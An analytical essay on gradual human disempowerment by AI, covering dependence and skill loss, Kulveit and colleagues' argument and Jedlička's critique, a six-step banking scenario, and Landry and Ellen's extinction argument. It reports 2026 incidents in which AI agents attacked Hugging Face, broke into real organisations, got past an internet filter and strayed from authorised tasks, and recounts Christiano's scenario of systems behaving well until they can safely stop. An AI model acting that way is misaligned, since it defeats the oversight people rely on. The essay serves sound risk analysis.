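Most remedies for manipulative AI systems require a company to hold a model back or manage without it for a while. Butler doubted that people could manage without their machines at all. According to a treatise in *Erewhon* (Standard Ebooks edition), suddenly losing steam power would not return people to their lives before steam. Steam had let the population grow, so losing it would be like doubling the population overnight without any more food. People therefore had to choose between a good deal of suffering now and slowly falling behind their own creations, according to the treatise.

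A machine that people can't manage without doesn't need to resist being switched off, because switching it off would do them too much harm. They may have become this dependent through a series of purchases that each made them better off.

### People's dependence on machines

Suppose a hospital's scheduling system does harm that the hospital values at 5 units a year, and replacing it would cost 2. The hospital replaces it. Now suppose the hospital had instead waited ten years, and the harm had grown to 20 a year. Replacing the system would now cost 50, because the hospital has let its human schedulers go and arranged its wards around the system. Someone who looks only at the coming year will keep the system, although it does four times as much harm as before.

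Going without AI becomes harder partly because people lose skill. Doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres used an AI system that points out possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI before and after the centres introduced the system. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. All the doctors were experienced, and the comparison covered only about three months before and three months after. But the study was not randomised, and the centres were doing many more colonoscopies in the second period, so tiredness or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. The study also did not measure how quickly the skill would return.

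*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The assistant did not make people significantly faster either. Those who asked it to explain things did much better on the test than those who had it write the code. A doctor whose skills have declined can practise again, but a profession whose recruits never learned the work will need teachers, who may have retired. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, even the writer who defended machines as extra limbs feared that the human body might become rudimentary once machines had made life easier.

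Other systems can also come to rely on a system that people want to remove. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million. An AI system that many businesses share could fail in the same way, although AI did not cause this failure.

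*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) offers the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent for gradual loss of control. Automated trading had spread through the American stock market over several years. Then one large sell order set off selling by other algorithms, and shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded in less than half an hour. Systems adopted slowly can therefore still fail suddenly. The precedent is also somewhat reassuring, because regulators responded by halting trade in any share whose price moves too fast.

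Most businesses do not yet depend on AI in this way. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, 22% of firms were using AI at the end of July 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier. At that pace, half would be using it by early 2031. These percentages don't distinguish a firm that uses AI for an occasional email from one that would have to close without it, and the number in the second group matters more here.

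*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how dependence on AI could spread from single firms to a whole economy. AI systems begin by writing emails and later supervise departments and supply chains. Once they set the pace of business, a firm needs more AI just to keep up. Eventually, removing AI from essential infrastructure would risk collapse, and people would have lost the skills to take over. An army couldn't give up its AI either, because it would lose to any opponent that kept its own. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that nothing in this process resembles a coup. They present it as a forecast and measure none of its steps. The colonoscopy study supports the step in which people lose skills, but only for one task over a few months.

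### Why institutions might stop serving people

Dependence makes mistakes hard to correct. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why an economy full of AI systems could start to go wrong in the first place, even if every system obeyed. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, campaigning and choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people's labour, taxes, consent and attention, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably skilled and more or less willing. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people in this way.

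Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. Firms pay people to work, and people spend the money on what they want. If AI did the work, that money would go elsewhere, and firms would have less reason to make things for people.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people buy 70 of them. If AI lets it grow to 1,000 while people's share falls to 10%, people will buy 100 units, over 40% more than before. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people are richer but have lost most of their influence over what the economy makes. Now suppose the supply of land and energy is fixed and is divided among buyers in proportion to their spending. People's share of it falls from 70% to 10%, and some may no longer be able to afford food or heating. This would be absolute disempowerment,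 in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy.

People might get no warning from wages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before AI has taken over all of them. While wages were rising, concerns about AI would seem mistaken.

Culture has so far needed people to spread it. An ideology that ruins its followers eventually runs short of them, which limits the damage it can do. If AI systems can also create, select and pass on ideas, an idea can keep spreading while the people who hold it suffer. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People shared its conversations, newspapers wrote about it, and later models learned from those texts.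 A short prompt could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. The case shows how a pattern can pass from one model to another, but Sydney did little harm and people did much of the copying, so it does not show that culture can do without people.

States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need gave governments a reason to educate people and extend political rights. Governments that rely mainly on oil revenue often respond less to their citizens, and a government that relied on taxes from AI companies might do the same. It could also replace soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse orders, with machines that don't.

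A healthy institution can correct a failing one, as when voters make the state restrain the economy, but a failing institution can also weaken a healthy one. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to change both laws and attitudes. A correction can also move the problem somewhere else. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they depend on it for income just as it is ceasing to depend on them for tax revenue. This makes people's control over the state more important, though it does not make the support a mistake.

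Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described two related kinds of failure in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. In the first, machine learning makes society much better at improving measurable proxies, such as the rate of reported crime, but no better at achieving what it wants, such as safety. In the second, training happens to produce systems that seek influence, and they behave well until some crisis makes it safe for them to stop.

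The problems in these accounts seem to need different remedies, and a society could solve any one of them and still have the others. Better measures of human benefit would help with Christiano's first problem, and better ways to detect hidden goals would help with his second. Neither would restore the bargaining power of people whose work nobody needs. Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with the harm that switching AI systems off would cause, which a society could reduce by keeping alternatives in working order.

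### A scenario in six steps

The following scenario shows how people in one country might gradually lose control of AI systems. The dates only indicate roughly how fast this might happen. A bank's AI system decides who gets loans, and the bank judges it by how many borrowers repay.

| Step | Local reason to take it | Support people still control | Sign that it has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027: The system drafts loan decisions and an officer signs them | Customers get an answer the same day and fewer borrowers default | Everything, including staff who can do the work by hand | Officers change fewer than 1 draft in 100 |
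| 2029: The bank drops the signature for most loans | Rival banks answer in seconds | Permission, money and a smaller lending staff | No person decides on more than half of lending by value |
| 2031: Banks stop training loan officers | There are no jobs for trainees | Permission, money and retired officers | In a drill, the bank can't complete one day's lending without AI |
| 2034: The state taxes AI profits heavily and pays every citizen an income | Wages and income tax are falling | Votes, permission, electricity and repair | Taxes on wages provide less than a quarter of revenue |
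| 2037: Ministers and voters use AI to understand financial law | The law has become too complicated to follow without it | Votes, courts, electricity and repair | Parliament can't get an assessment of the systems that doesn't rely on them |
| 2040: Parliament suspends automated lending, then restores it four days later | Firms can't pay suppliers or staff | All of the above, on paper | The suspension ends before anyone has fixed the fault |

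In this scenario, the fault that alarms parliament in 2040 begins in about 2029. Firms run mostly by AI have low costs and repay reliably, so the bank's AI lending system lends to them more readily than to restaurants and builders. The firms spend much of the money on AI services, including some from the same lineage of AI that made the loans, so that lineage earns more and spreads. It needs no goal beyond predicting repayment for this to happen, and the bank's figures look excellent every year.

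AI depends on people for electricity and repair in all six steps. People still lose control, because they come to depend on AI so heavily that they can't use the power they have over it. In 2027 the bank could return to manual lending within a week, though some customers would be impatient. After 2031 it would first have to train people for several years. Prevention is therefore easiest before anything has visibly gone wrong, which is also when the case for spending money on it is weakest.

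These signs can be hard to interpret. An officer who changes 1 draft in 100 may be inattentive, or the drafts may be good. The bank could find out by putting deliberate mistakes in the drafts and counting how many the officers catch. For a whole economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, how much these systems spend without supervision, and how complex legislation becomes. No single figure would settle whether people had lost control, but a drill in which a bank tries to work without AI comes close, because it directly tests whether people can stop using it.

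The scenario assumes that many people do very little for 13 years. Loan officers don't strike, restaurant owners don't complain to their representatives, and no bank advertises human service.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for this assumption. His main targets are Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes how many moderate AI harms could build up until society collapses. He credits both with bringing society into a debate that was mostly about technology. But he finds that in their accounts people are passive as technology changes society. He also says the accounts include only feedback loops that make matters worse, and none that slow the process down.

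His first correction is that people respond to what they believe is happening, which may differ from what is happening. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Workers may likewise turn against AI because they blame it for layoffs, whether or not it caused them.

Beliefs can also lead to organised action. Jedlička mentions the Luddites, who broke textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when labourers destroyed threshing machines. Recent protests over AI have included hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data and the American screenwriters' 2023 campaign for rules on AI. Workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička imagines a country splitting between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work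 or freedom to it.

Countries will probably also differ in how AI affects them. Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be global and permanent, but Jedlička points out that institutions put countries on different paths and keep them there. For example, a British law settled a long dispute over the width of railway track in 1846, and the choice lasted. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and protects workers more strongly, while the Chinese state controls companies and public debate more tightly. Jedlička thinks AI may therefore spread at different speeds and have different results in different countries.

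Finally, close contact with AI could have opposite effects on people. He cites a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed bonds with touch-responsive robots within days and turned to them for comfort while their mothers were away. People with such attachments may defend AI. But psychologists have also found that people who feel their freedom is threatened often try hard to regain it, so someone whose assistant manages their life too closely may rebel against it.

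Jedlička calls the possible result a "social singularity", a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect a technological singularity. A technological singularity is a point at which AI advances beyond human control, and the social one could come before it. Warnings about gradual disempowerment might then not come true, because people who believed them would act to prevent it.

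The critique makes it hard to treat gradual disempowerment as the default outcome, but it is not a refutation, and Jedlička doesn't claim it is.

He acknowledges that the future could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest breaks out, that revolts can fail and strengthen whoever suppresses them, and that a more intelligent AI might upset society in ways people have never had to correct. He does not estimate how strong each mechanism is, so his account widens the range of possible futures without showing which are likely.

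His examples of resistance also had mixed results. The Luddites failed to stop the looms from spreading. The screenwriters did better because the studios needed scripts and could not yet get them elsewhere. In Emerson's terms, a strike works to the extent that the employer depends on the strikers. Loan officers could have forced the banks to bargain in 2029, but by 2034 they would have had only their votes and the ability to cause disruption. Public anger may therefore come in time if people can see the harm early, but it may come too late if each step looks like an improvement.

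Other critics would argue that the law keeps people in control. Companies have human owners and states have voters, and neither group loses its rights when a machine does the work. As long as courts enforce those rights, shareholders can dismiss managers and parliaments can ban products. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's reply that England's landed aristocracy kept its property during the Industrial Revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This example shows that ownership can fail to preserve influence, but it doesn't show that influence passes to machines, because the aristocrats lost power to other people. If a few owners kept effective control of AI, most people could be powerless even though humans were still in control.

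The comparison with oil states has a similar weakness. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found any. Institutions can therefore outlast the need that helped to create them. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, so we can't infer from its example how long such institutions would last if the state needed nobody.

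Competition can also protect people, because firms that serve customers badly lose them. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service staff. A year later its chief executive told Bloomberg that quality had suffered and that the company was recruiting people again. This is good evidence that firms can reverse automation. But Klarna's customers could notice bad service at once, and the company could still find people who knew how to do the job. Competition protects people less when they can't see the harm, and even less when most of a firm's customers are other AI systems.

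Institutions have also dealt with slow harms that nobody foresaw. Chin describes how, in 1974, scientists proposed that gases in refrigerators and air conditioners might be destroying the ozone layer. In 1987, governments signed a treaty to phase them out. Jedlička mentions the less encouraging case of fossil fuels, whose effect on the climate became clear only after whole economies had come to rely on them. Manufacturers could replace the refrigerator gases fairly cheaply, which nobody could do with coal and oil. Whether AI becomes as hard to replace as fossil fuels depends largely on whether people maintain usable alternatives to it.

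The critics are right that gradual disempowerment is not inevitable. Their case is strongest now, while AI companies need human customers and most firms could manage without AI, but it gets weaker as those conditions change. Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on AI's autonomy, taxes on its revenue and stronger democratic processes. They expect limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get round rules that prevent more profit.

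### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, two developers showed that they could pause some of their work. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

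The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause in training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

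These decisions are evidence that people have not already lost control. Two companies with a lot of money at stake withdrew support from their own systems, and one gave up a planned product. They acted within weeks, on evidence from tests and monitoring, before any law required it.

But the August pauses were short and covered only part of the companies' work. OpenAI shifted most of the computing power it withdrew from Astra to other models. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run. In February, Semafor had reported that Anthropic was dropping its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

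In Butler's treatise, an engine driver can stop his engine at any moment, but he only ever wants to stop where his employers have told him to, because they provide his food and warmth. An AI developer can likewise stop a training run at any moment, but its investors, customers and rivals give it reasons to start again.

A short pause doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI restarted because of this pressure. Two weeks may be enough to repair a faulty test environment, and restarting after the repair would be sensible. To judge whether that happened, outsiders would need to know which repairs OpenAI had planned and which it had finished when it restarted. The new incident came 23 days after the restart, which suggests that some weaknesses remained, though they may not have been the ones OpenAI set out to repair.

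The pauses were also a fairly easy test, because customers keep the models they already have when a developer pauses training. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks were using every hour would be much harder, and no developer has had to do that on a large scale.

### If machines no longer needed people

In all these scenarios, people still have something that AI systems need. Lo and Zhao's model suggests that selection gives AI less reason to help people as it becomes better at restoring itself. Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen go much further and argue that once machines can maintain and reproduce themselves without people, they will eventually destroy all life on Earth, even if their makers gave them good goals.

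In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen calls the process substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the material something is made of, such as silicon for chips or carbon compounds for bodies. His argument concerns machinery that makes its own replacement parts. The parts vary because the machinery learns new code, repairs itself and connects old components in new ways. Selection then favours the parts whose effects on their surroundings help them stay in service or produce more copies. Over time the machinery changes the environment to suit itself, and what suits it would kill us. For example, chip production involves temperatures above 1,400 °C, while our bodies need something close to room temperature. Ellen reports Landry's estimate that the process would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years.

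*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, sets out the argument in nine steps. Readers who discussed it online, including some who defended it, agreed that the fifth step matters most. This step holds that a superintelligent AI would need more control to preserve its original goals than any system can have. The summary does not prove this step and claims only that the whole argument is plausible. It contrasts the pressure of a gas, which we can predict because the random movements of the atoms average out, with the paths of three bodies orbiting one another, which we can't predict for long because small errors grow. If the effects of a machine economy are more like the three bodies, no amount of intelligence would let an AI foresee them all.

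An AI could still correct effects that it had failed to foresee. Suppose a harmful variant makes a fraction a more copies of itself in each cycle than ordinary parts do, and checks remove a fraction d of those copies. The variant becomes more common only if

(1 + a)(1 − d) > 1

A variant with a 10% advantage dies out if checks remove more than about 9% of its copies. Whether control fails therefore depends on the size of the advantage and the share of copies removed, and the principle of natural selection does not determine either.

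Ellen answers that checks remove only the variants they can detect. For the rest, d is close to zero, so any advantage is enough for them to spread. This is a serious point, similar to the danger of training a model until its monitor stops finding anything wrong. But a variant that threatens life must also leave traces in the air, the water or living things. An AI that cared about people could watch for those effects without inspecting every component, and shut down whatever caused them. Ellen replies that temperature and pressure are easy to measure but countless subtler conditions are not. He may be right, but he would still have to show that changes too subtle to detect would add up to something lethal.

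One commenter on Ellen's post proposed several ways an AI could avoid endangering people. Copies of the AI could constantly compare their software and disable any copy that had changed. The AI could keep its industry on uninhabited planets. It could also understand from the argument that its continued existence would endanger people, and shut itself down after leaving the world in better order. The commenter pointed out that the argument fails if any such method works.

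Ellen doubts that methods for correcting single errors in stored data would work for a whole economy of interacting machines. A defender of the argument cited the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight, even though two earlier disasters had led to tighter controls. That case shows that control sometimes fails, but not that failures must accumulate until control is gone. Airlines fly millions of people safely despite such failures.

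Even if Landry and Ellen are right about what would happen over centuries, they have not shown that nobody can align an individual AI, meaning give it goals that serve people. An aligned AI could keep its goals for its whole working life while its distant successors drifted away from them. Landry and Ellen's argument is about whether good goals would last in a large, changing population of machines that people could no longer correct. On that narrower question, the summary makes a good point about dependence. People have a strong reason not to ruin the natural world, because they would die with it. Self-sufficient machines would lack that reason, so they would protect living things only if their values led them to.
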